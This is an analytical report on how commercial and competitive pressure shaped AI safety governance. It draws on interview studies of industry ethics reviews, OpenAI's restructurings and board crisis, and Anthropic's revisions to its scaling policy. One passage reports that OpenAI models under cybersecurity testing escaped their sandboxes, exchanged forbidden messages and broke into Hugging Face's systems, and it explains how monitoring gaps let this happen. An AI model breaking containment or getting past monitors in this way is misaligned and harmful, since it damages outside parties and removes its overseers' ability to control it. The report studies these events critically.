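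Three arguments did persuade product teams: that a law might require the change, that the change would improve the product, and that the company was already facing a public crisis. The legal argument worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer could overrule any number of unhappy executives. But when there was no legal risk in the near future and fairness work clearly hurt the product, another said, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Staff could get ethics work done mainly when it also served the company. Protecting the public from a rare catastrophe may not fit any of the three arguments until a law requires it or the catastrophe has happened.

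Researchers who invent the technology reported similar trouble. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact*, interviewed 25 researchers at 12 companies in the summer of 2023. Nine described colleagues who overlooked advice about possible harms. One development team ignored a research group's guidelines when it built facial recognition into tools for the company's own workers. Another researcher published a paper on the limitations of some AI models, then found that a product team had already built those models into new features. One participant said they and their colleagues were less willing to tell managers about possible harms because of earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers, though this single account can't establish how widespread the fear was.

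All three studies relied on small groups of volunteers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who declined may have had worse experiences, or they may have had no complaints. The studies also provide little evidence about frontier labs. Everyone in two of them worked at companies with about 5,000 or more employees, which rules out OpenAI and Anthropic as they were in 2023, but not Google or Meta. In TIME, Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (2024) described a government-commissioned report that found serious worries about safety among workers at leading AI companies. But staff can have a lot of influence over products and still worry about them, so these findings don't show how much power they have.

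### More formal reviews, but the same complaint

Companies have since made this work more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts often did the work when they happened to notice a problem. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs, standard tests and oversight committees. Some employees' job targets now include documenting how a model performs, which gives them a reason to do it properly.

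Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers, old and new, report that companies often give this work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Specialist teams were understaffed, and some had to fit their tests into product teams' schedules. Most of the papers rest on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but are not outsiders to it.

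Formal review gives staff some power. At several companies that Ahlawat and colleagues covered, a product had to pass a review before release, and reviewers could insist on the most important changes first and leave others for later. But one employee at a company with such a process was told before a major launch, "You have 3 months before we ship", no matter what the employee found.

Newer interview studies are scarce and include few people at leading labs. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Red teamers deliberately attack an AI system to find its faults before other people do. The interviewees described resistance from their organisations, and risks to vulnerable users that nobody noticed until after release. More than half had been doing the work for less than a year, which probably made it harder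 to stand up to product managers. Only six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, while others worked at universities, at independent testing firms or on government projects. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, interviewed 17 AI safety and ethics researchers, only one of whom worked in industry.

### How a review loses influence

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that oversight can keep its formal place in a company while losing its influence over decisions. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression" and distinguishes it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly for show. Managers may sincerely want ethical review and still organise the work so that review changes very little.

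The comparison uses public documents and press reports, which Frimpong analysed alone, without interviews or inside access. It includes only companies that were under strong competitive pressure and already had public controversies over governance, so it can't show how common the problem is or whether competition caused it. OpenAI's disbanding of its safety teams fits the argument, but public documents don't reliably show why a company disbands a team. The evidence is weakest for Microsoft, where Frimpong found little visible conflict and relied largely on how fast the company was adding AI to its products.

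The interviews are more useful for explaining how a review could lose influence. The simplest reason is that reviewers can give advice but cannot block a product team's plans. Ahlawat and colleagues report that one ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product team saw those uses as an exciting selling point, so it kept them and accepted more cautious advice about other parts of the system.

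Reviewers also run out of time when development overruns and the launch date stays fixed. A late review leaves fewer remedies, because collecting better training data takes far longer than blocking a list of words. One company hurriedly introduced such a list across all its systems before some public demonstrations, and the list broke some of those systems.

Harm can be missed when each team believes that another is checking for it. Many of the researchers Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed thought that product teams should deal with any harm from the researchers' work. Some did not know whether a product would use their work, in one case because of non-disclosure agreements between teams at the same company. Some of the product teams that Ali and colleagues heard about regarded ethics as "somebody else's problem".

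Employees win promotion by meeting launch deadlines and improving their team's figures, so anyone who raises a problem may damage their own prospects and their colleagues'. Holmstrom and Milgrom found the same difficulty with rewarding only the measurable part of a job. One junior researcher worried that people, especially those under 18, might misuse a face-swapping program, but said nothing because the manager was so excited about it.

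That researcher saw the moral question and chose not to raise it, whereas in ethical fading people stop noticing such questions. Frimpong takes the idea from Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), who described how people lose sight of moral considerations as they concentrate on goals such as growth or efficiency. Interviews are bad at detecting this, because people can't report something they never noticed. A director told Ali and colleagues that no ethical problem had ever come up around a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in the company's algorithms. This may be an example of ethical fading, or the director may simply have been defending the company.

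Kate wins cooperation by talking about better products, but this tactic could make ethical fading worse. A team that asks whether users will be satisfied, instead of who might get hurt, may forget about people who never use the product.

### One launch, from concern to decision

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a voice assistant in 12 weeks and has set aside the last six for safety review. Training the model takes four weeks longer than planned. The company has already announced the release date, so the safety reviewer gets two weeks instead of six.

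Lena discovers that the assistant can copy anyone's voice from a ten-second recording. A criminal could use it to phone someone and pose as a relative who urgently needs money. She suggests making users prove that the voice is their own, a check that would take five weeks to build. She can recommend the check, but she can't stop the launch if it's left out.

Lena asks the research team for help, but the researchers think the product team should decide how people use the model. The product team asks the lawyers, who reply that no law requires the check and that safety is Lena's job. An engineer on the product team agrees with her but stays silent because the whole team's promotions depend on launching this quarter.

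At the final meeting, the voice check appears on a list of missing features, next to an estimate of how many new users it would put off. The product manager, Omar, compares it with the other features on the list. Nobody mentions the victims of fraud, most of whom would not be customers, because the people in the meeting no longer see the decision as a moral one. The company launches on time with a warning notice and a plan to add the check later.

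Nobody at the company decided that fraud was acceptable. A veto would have let Lena delay the launch, but she might have missed the problem if the review had been any shorter. With the full six weeks, she would have written a better report, but Omar could still have set it aside. A company that fixes only one weakness in its review may therefore see little change in its products.

### When the product team is right

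Omar may have had good reasons for his decision. Suppose people who have lost their voices through illness want the assistant to speak for them using old recordings. Lena's check would shut them out because they can't speak to prove who they are. Omar might know this from talking to users every week, while Lena has had two weeks with the product.

Ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said some product teams argued that they understood their own systems best and disliked outsiders telling them what was right for their platform. According to the ethics staff, when these teams acted alone, they sometimes produced badly designed fixes that the ethics staff had to redo. Several ethics staff still accepted that their job was to supply information. One was frustrated by how often product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should make the final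 decision because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

Reviewers can also look for the wrong thing. All but two of the 25 researchers in the study by Deng, Barocas and Vaughan confused the harm their results might do to society with matters such as protecting study participants. A computational biologist thought there was little need to worry about biological weapons because the government would notice anyone making them. A company that blocks every mention of certain identities to prevent abuse may erase the groups it meant to protect. Giving badly informed reviewers a veto would delay products without making them much safer.

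To judge whether safety staff have too little power, a company would need to compare the harm their reviews prevent with the benefits they delay. None of the interview studies measures either. Counting the changes that reviewers obtain could mislead, because the count could be low either because reviewers are powerless or because product teams fix problems early, knowing a review is coming.

Two of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed recalled problems with generative AI products that staff had known about before release and that later made the news. Those cases suggest that the companies should have listened, but people remember such warnings far better than warnings about problems that never happened. A better record would list every concern that reviewers raised, what the company did about it, and what happened after release.

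## What did the need for capital do to OpenAI?

OpenAI began as a charity that owed nothing to investors and is now a company whose shareholders can earn unlimited profits. It changed its legal form in 2019 and again in 2025, both times to raise more money. A nonprofit board has kept formal control throughout, but when it dismissed the chief executive in 2023, the decision was reversed after five days. The need for capital explains the changes of legal form well. It explains the loss of safety teams less well, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI slowed its most advanced training despite strong financial reasons to hurry.

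### Donations were not enough

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, so nobody could take a profit from it or dismiss its directors for failing to make one. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

Elon Musk was one of OpenAI's largest donors. He later sued OpenAI, and in January 2026 the federal court hearing the case set out the undisputed history in its *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk had given about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could ever pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most valuable work at least as well as people.

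OpenAI's founders disagreed about how to raise capital. Elon Musk suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", while Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop donating unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman assured him they wanted to keep it.

Brockman was less certain in his private notes. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote that September. In November he wrote that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and converted it three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and days later that it would be "nice to be making the billions". At the 2026 trial he disclosed a stake worth $30 billion, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope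 At OpenAI Trial*.

The private notes are better evidence of a motive than a founding announcement, but they came out in a lawsuit, where Musk's lawyers had good reason to pick the most damaging lines. They also record a fight over control. The founders agreed that they needed far more money but disagreed about who would be in charge once they had it. Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

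Musk left the board in February 2018. A few weeks later Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

### A limit on profits

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, to sell stakes to investors and share profits with its staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

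The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that this limit was generous, since someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after earning $1 billion. Microsoft negotiated its own limits, which the court's order lists.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Limit on its profits | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
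| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |

OpenAI had said that the multiple would fall in later rounds, and it did. But the last limit was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, more than doubling after four increases, so it would restrict only investors whose returns grew even faster.

In return for its investment, Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's cloud computing. In 2019 it also received an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during that year. OpenAI usually cited safety as the reason for its secrecy, as it had with GPT-2 that February, but here it had agreed by contract to secrecy in return for capital, although only for one model.

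OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. The nonprofit's directors kept the legal right to run everything, but the people they governed now had a financial interest in the company's growth, and one partner supplied the computers. Some senior staff left in the following years, including the founders of Anthropic.

### Five days in November 2023

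On 17 November 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The four were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave almost no details.

The dismissal was legally effective, and neither staff nor investors had a vote that could reverse it, but they could leave. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of those employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

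OpenAI's board lost control because it could dismiss the chief executive but could not make anyone keep working for it. The company could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computers, and both were available to Altman if he left. Bell Labs, by contrast, had an income that was protected even when its managers made unpopular choices.

The hundreds of people who signed the letter may have had motives besides their shares, including concern for the mission. According to a report carried by Sarkariforms, an employee named Campbell told the jury that she backed Altman's return because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to AI safety. Others may have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board would not explain itself. The letter doesn't show how many signed for each reason.

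People involved also disagree about why the board acted. At the trial, Toner cited concerns about Altman's honesty, his resistance to the board's oversight, what she called his manipulation of its processes, and complaints from two senior managers. She had first learned of ChatGPT's release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

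WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired, reached a different verdict on whether all this justified dismissing Altman. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI paid for the review and published only the summary, but this last finding is broadly consistent with the directors' testimony.

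The directors complained that they could not trust what Altman told them. The popular story of a safety-minded board stopping a reckless salesman goes beyond the evidence. Their complaint still matters for safety, because a board that learns of a major release from a staff member's question can't weigh its risks beforehand.

### A public benefit corporation

In February 2022 Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a new OpenAI structure suited to "a more commercial effort", partly to remove the nonprofit from "formal control". Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* dates the effort to restructure from the crisis of 2023, almost two years later. The crisis probably made investors keener on a change that Altman already wanted.

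The Japanese company SoftBank announced in 2025 that its investment of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that ordinary shares and a stronger voice for shareholders were seen as critical to raising the billions OpenAI still needed.

OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have separated the nonprofit from the business. A public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a social purpose as well as profit, would have run the business, while the nonprofit funded health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated for nearly a year and won large concessions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company when the restructuring took effect in October 2025.

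| | Nonprofit, 2015 | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Public benefit corporation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could dismiss whom | The board could dismiss executives | The nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's executives | The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, and so can a two-thirds vote of shareholders, within limits |
| What investors could earn | Nothing | Up to 100 times their money in the first round, less later | No limit |
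| Duty to the mission | Governed every decision | Came before profit in every decision | Comes before profit on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |

The strongest protections are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if the company's risk rules allow it. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and must approve any change to the company's mission.

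Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the deal, called the result much better than the original proposal but worse than the 2019 structure. The mission's priority does not clearly extend to other matters where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern AGI, which the earlier structure had excluded from Microsoft's licence.

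Shareholders can dismiss directors with two-thirds of the vote, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation began with 26% of the shares, Microsoft with about 27%, and other investors and staff with 47%. If every share carries one vote, shareholders could reach two-thirds without the Foundation only if Microsoft took part and about nine-tenths of all the shares outside the Foundation were voted the same way.

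The bigger weakness is that the same people sit on both boards, so they would have to dismiss colleagues, or themselves, for decisions they had helped to make. At first Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only director of the OpenAI Foundation who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation later appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and he has no vote on the company's board. It has also appointed two business leaders, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

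The Foundation also gains when the company grows. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years, or about 17% a year. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented this as a benefit of the deal, because OpenAI's success would pay for the Foundation's work on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. Not For Private Gain warned that it might tempt the Foundation to favour speed. Both points are right, and the conflict between them would be strongest when a committee had to decide whether to delay a valuable model.

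Investors gained most clearly. Profit payments to Microsoft from its three main investments had been capped at a total of $92 billion, before annual increases. When the deal closed, its OpenAI shares were worth about $135 billion, with no cap on how much they could rise. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a limit on future profit payments is not the same as a share price.

### What the court did not decide

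Musk sued in August 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. She also saw evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. In January 2026 she allowed his main claims to go to trial.

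After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal.

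Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but the verdict does not clear OpenAI of abandoning its mission. The emails, notes and investment terms in evidence are as informative as they were before the verdict. Musk was not a neutral guardian of the charity, however, because he owned a rival AI company.

### Superalignment and its compute

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", for use over those four years.

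The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured when it made the promise. Suppose that was 100 units, so the team was due 20. If OpenAI's total then grew 3.3 times in a year, as the world's AI computing capacity has done, the team would have only 6% of the new total, even if OpenAI kept its promise in full.

OpenAI apparently did not keep its promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it never received close to 20%. Both of the team's leaders resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

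Leike explained his resignation on the social network X, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, by contrast, said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI said that it was spreading the members of Leike's team across its research groups.

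Leike's account deserves weight because he ran the team and gave up a senior job. He also took a risk by criticising OpenAI, since departing staff who did so could lose their shares under its exit agreements. But he was arguing for a larger share of a scarce resource, and every research team at a frontier lab wants more chips. His complaint is consistent with commercial pressure, because customers were using the same kind of chips. Proving that link would require OpenAI to release records showing which projects received the compute that Superalignment asked for.

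### Advertising and the Mission Alignment team

In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded another team with a similar name, Mission Alignment, which it had created in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the team's six or seven members had moved to similar work elsewhere, and described the change as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

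The closure of Superalignment is much stronger evidence of a change in priorities than the closure of Mission Alignment. Mission Alignment was small, it did not run a major research programme, and OpenAI had not promised it a share of compute. OpenAI closed it while looking for new revenue, but no public evidence connects the two.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the same week, as the company began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. She did connect her resignation to revenue. In a New York Times essay quoted in City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?*, she described users' conversations as "an archive of human candour that has no precedent". People had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and money without expecting anyone to sell advertising around it.

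Hitzig did not object to all advertising. She accepted in her essay that AI was expensive to run and that advertisements could be an important source of revenue. But she feared that OpenAI would follow its own rules at first, then find reasons to loosen them as it came to depend on the income. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements clearly and keep conversations private from advertisers, and it argued that the revenue would let more people use ChatGPT free or cheaply.

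These positions are compatible, because OpenAI could keep every promise in 2026 and still face a harder choice once advertising paid a large part of its costs. A fair test of Hitzig's prediction would be whether the company weakens those rules later, especially after a bad quarter. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) grouped her departure with others from OpenAI and Anthropic that week, but the resignations may not share a cause.

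### The slowdown of summer 2026

The best evidence that OpenAI did not simply decline under commercial pressure is that it slowed the release of Astra, an upcoming model, in August 2026. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models had escaped the isolated computers where they were supposed to work and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

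Press accounts of what followed vary. The headline of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, could suggest that all training stopped, and Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* describes the hack as having "stopped OpenAI cold". The company's own statement is narrower. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, the company listed several measures:

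- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards for completing tasks.
- It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, with no end date, while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- Immediately after the incident, it stopped its frontier models from working on research computers where they could run code or reach the internet, then restored this work case by case.
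- It left a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules.

OpenAI paused one kind of training for more than two weeks while other training continued. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. OpenAI was short of chips and competing with Anthropic, so it had to take that compute from other work.

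But the slowdown came after avoidable harm. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had already seen agents exchanging forbidden messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarms led it to investigate.

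OpenAI had also protected its products better than its experiments. It tested the models without many of the safeguards in customers' versions, and it was not running the monitors that could have caught the break-ins. In later tests, the normal ChatGPT setup made such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI had a sound reason to remove some safeguards, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Still, the gap is what one would expect from Tsoy's model, since a company has most reason to prevent the faults its paying customers would notice.

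OpenAI's motives for slowing down are harder to establish than its actions. TechSpot wondered how much pressure from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the decision. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. A second break-in could have ruined those plans. Commercial caution and concern for the public would both favour a pause. Neither of OpenAI's statements credits the Foundation's safety committee with the decision, so the episode is not evidence that the new structure works.

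The pause was too short to stop Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over their handling of sensitive information.

### Which changes can money explain?

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. At that rate of loss, the $1 billion its founders announced in 2015 would cover just over eight days, and Musk's donations about eight hours.

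Revenue growth may also have stalled. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, put annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A company with losses this large has to keep persuading investors that it will earn much more later, which gives it a reason to release products quickly and find new ones to sell.

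Documents tie three changes directly to funding. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019 because donations could not pay for computers and staff. It agreed not to open-source one model as part of its deal with Microsoft. It removed the limits on profits in 2025 while a major investor was threatening to halve its investment. Advertising also belongs on this list, since its purpose is to bring in revenue.

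The link to the need for capital is weaker for Superalignment. There is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but the commercial reason for the shortage is inferred. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment while it was looking for revenue, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Altman's dismissal began as a dispute over honesty and oversight, although employees' shares and Microsoft's offer helped to reverse it. The 2026 slowdown went against the immediate pressure to earn money.

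The need for capital did not settle every term of the deals. In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company, and the attorneys general refused. Investors still accepted the revised deal, which includes a safety committee that can block a release. They needed shares without a profit limit, but were evidently willing to let the nonprofit keep some of its power.

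## Has Anthropic kept its founding commitments under competition?

Competition has weakened Anthropic's promises more clearly than its conduct. The company has kept the main protections it built under its early safety rules, but in February 2026 it withdrew its best-known promise, which was to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. In the same year, it lost government business rather than allow certain military uses of its models, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

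### The founding argument

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic feared the technology they went on to build. Their case for building it anyway has four steps:

1. Several organisations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not any one of them takes part.
2. Some dangers appear only in the strongest models, so safety researchers need to work with those models.
3. Such models cost far more than donors will give, so a lab needs investors and paying customers.
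4. A careful lab that competes successfully can show that safety measures are practical, which puts pressure on rivals and governments to adopt them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still reasons this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends heavily on how they build it.

Anthropic calls the fourth step a "race to the top", and some evidence supports it. In a post explaining its new safety rules, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its own. California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks. But governments were already discussing them when Anthropic published its first one, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.

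The argument also omits that a careful lab, though it may be a better leader than a careless one, is one more competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. Anthropic's presence helps only if it sometimes behaves differently from its rivals when doing so hurts its business. The company tried to make this believable through an unusual form of ownership and written rules about when it would stop.

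### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI has been since 2025. This legal form allows its directors to give up profit for safety but does not require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for ignoring the public purpose.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply directors who take that purpose seriously. When Anthropic described the Trust in September 2023, it had five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first five, including Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them appoint and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the number they could appoint was to grow to a majority of the board within four years.

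A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the trustees gain power. Anthropic did not give the percentages in its 2023 description, though they determine whether a few big investors could make such a change together. Like the OpenAI board of 2023, the trustees can't make employees stay or investors keep funding the company.

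### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) in September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter requirements than the one below. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

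Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models were reaching. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether with more compute or better algorithms.

To stop in time, Anthropic had to detect a danger before a model fully posed it. It planned to test a model every three months and whenever the model's "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to detect warning signs at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. If the danger began at 60 units, for example, the tests should detect warning signs from 10 units upwards. A model that showed none at 9.9 units would be tested again by 39.6, well before it reached 60.

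If a test suggested that a model was close to the next level before that level's protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could continue if it found that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put the required security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

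Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", during which customers could keep using the existing models. It allowed itself one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to proposals from the British government, Anthropic described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting the rules unilaterally.

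### Early exceptions

Anthropic began to loosen the promise well before 2026. In October 2024, it broadened the emergency exception into one about competitors, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI. Under the wording, which remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would also have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act. This exception came close to the excuse that the 2023 footnote had ruled out.

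Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists two more changes from 2025 in its record of revisions. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its Level 4 tests before it first trained a Level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May it stopped requiring Level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, because it thought the main threats did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. The same month, it activated Level 3 protections for the first time.

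Both explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic published each change. But the company relaxed these requirements just before it would have had to meet them, which is when they would have started to constrain it. Anthropic kept the main rule. In 2025 it still committed to pause training if a model needed Level 3 security that was not ready and, as a last resort, to withdraw or delete the model.

### What changed in February 2026

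Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's 2025 rules required, at a minimum, protection against theft by hostile states for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. In 2026 Anthropic changed that requirement to a recommendation for the industry. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects and keep complete records of how it develops its AI.

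| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Use temporary protections; failing that, pause, withdraw or delete | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must admit the overall risk |
| February 2026 | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong protections | No promise to delay unless Anthropic is clearly ahead |
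| July 2026 | As in February, and "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in February |

The two remaining promises to delay cover the easier cases. Anthropic can wait if it has a clear lead, and it loses little by waiting if all its close rivals are careful. Neither promise applies to a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation the founders' argument was about.

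Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a list of safety goals, which it describes as public but not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months that gives its reasons for continuing. An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if Anthropic has significantly redacted it and it covers a model that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress into one.

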